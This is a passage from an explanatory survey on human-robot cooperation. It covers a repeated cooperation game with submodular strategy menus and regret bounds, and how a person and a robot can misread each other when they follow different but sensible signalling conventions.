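Also in July 2026, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied pairs who learn to cooperate over many short rounds, each with one action and one reply. The person's preference can change between rounds in any way that doesn't depend on the players' past actions.

A strategy for the robot is a menu with one response for each human action, and the person picks the entry with the highest reward. If the person and the robot each have five actions and the person has one of ten possible preferences, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. But adding an entry to a menu never helps more than adding it to a shorter version of the same menu. This property, called submodularity, lets efficient algorithms reach about 63% of the maximum, as it does for Cakmak and Lopes's choice of demonstrations.

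The person runs such an algorithm privately and changes menus rarely, while the robot learns by trial and error how to respond to each action. Over T rounds, their total reward may fall short of 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would earn, but the shortfall grows no faster than about T^(3/4). At that rate, cutting the average shortfall per round to a tenth may take 10,000 times as many rounds. Computing time grows only polynomially with the numbers of preferences and actions.

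This method requires more of the person than any of the others, because its guarantee holds only if the person follows the algorithm. It also lets the robot see the reward after each round, which the original CIRL game does not allow. The reward reveals less here than it would in that game, because the preference may be different in the next round.

### When two sensible conventions collide

Two players who solve the game can still pick different solutions, because several codes may work, as in the office supplies game. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object, and the colours can match or be swapped.

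A person and a robot can misunderstand each other even when both follow sensible codes. In Fisac and colleagues' kitchen example, waiting at one point means the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, waiting means the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have prepared tomatoes. If a person in the second kitchen wants soup but waits to show approval of what the robot has just done, the robot will start on a sandwich.

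People often settle on whichever option stands out, which economists call a focal point. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build this into their method by starting both players' reasoning from the same literal human. In the block game, a block beside the stack comes to mean shape A because a literal human who wanted A would put it there. The two buttons have no such literal meaning. If pressing them earns no reward in itself, a literal robot learns nothing from either press, and the method gives no way to choose between the codes.

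Real teachers also invent signals that a model may lack. In the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, people in the show group swerved on the way to one goal more often than people in the do group, perhaps to emphasize that they then headed straight for it. The pedagogic model didn't predict this, so a robot using that model could misinterpret it. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that communicative demonstration depends on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, which gives a pause or a repetition its significance.

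According to Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, robots usually assume that people use a single interaction strategy, although the same action can mean several things. A robot could consider several strategies, but it would then have to learn both the person's code and their reward from the same few actions. If half of people used one button code and half used the other, the robot could learn nothing about the reward from a red press until it had other evidence of which code this person used.

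Agreeing on a code beforehand avoids much of this. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, the players can share a dictionary that translates sequences of human actions into robot strategies. The person can then announce a new strategy instead of waiting for the robot to discover it, which improves the bound on the total shortfall over T rounds from about T^(3/4) to about √T. Reducing the bound on the average shortfall to a tenth then takes about 100 times as many rounds, rather than 10,000 times as many.
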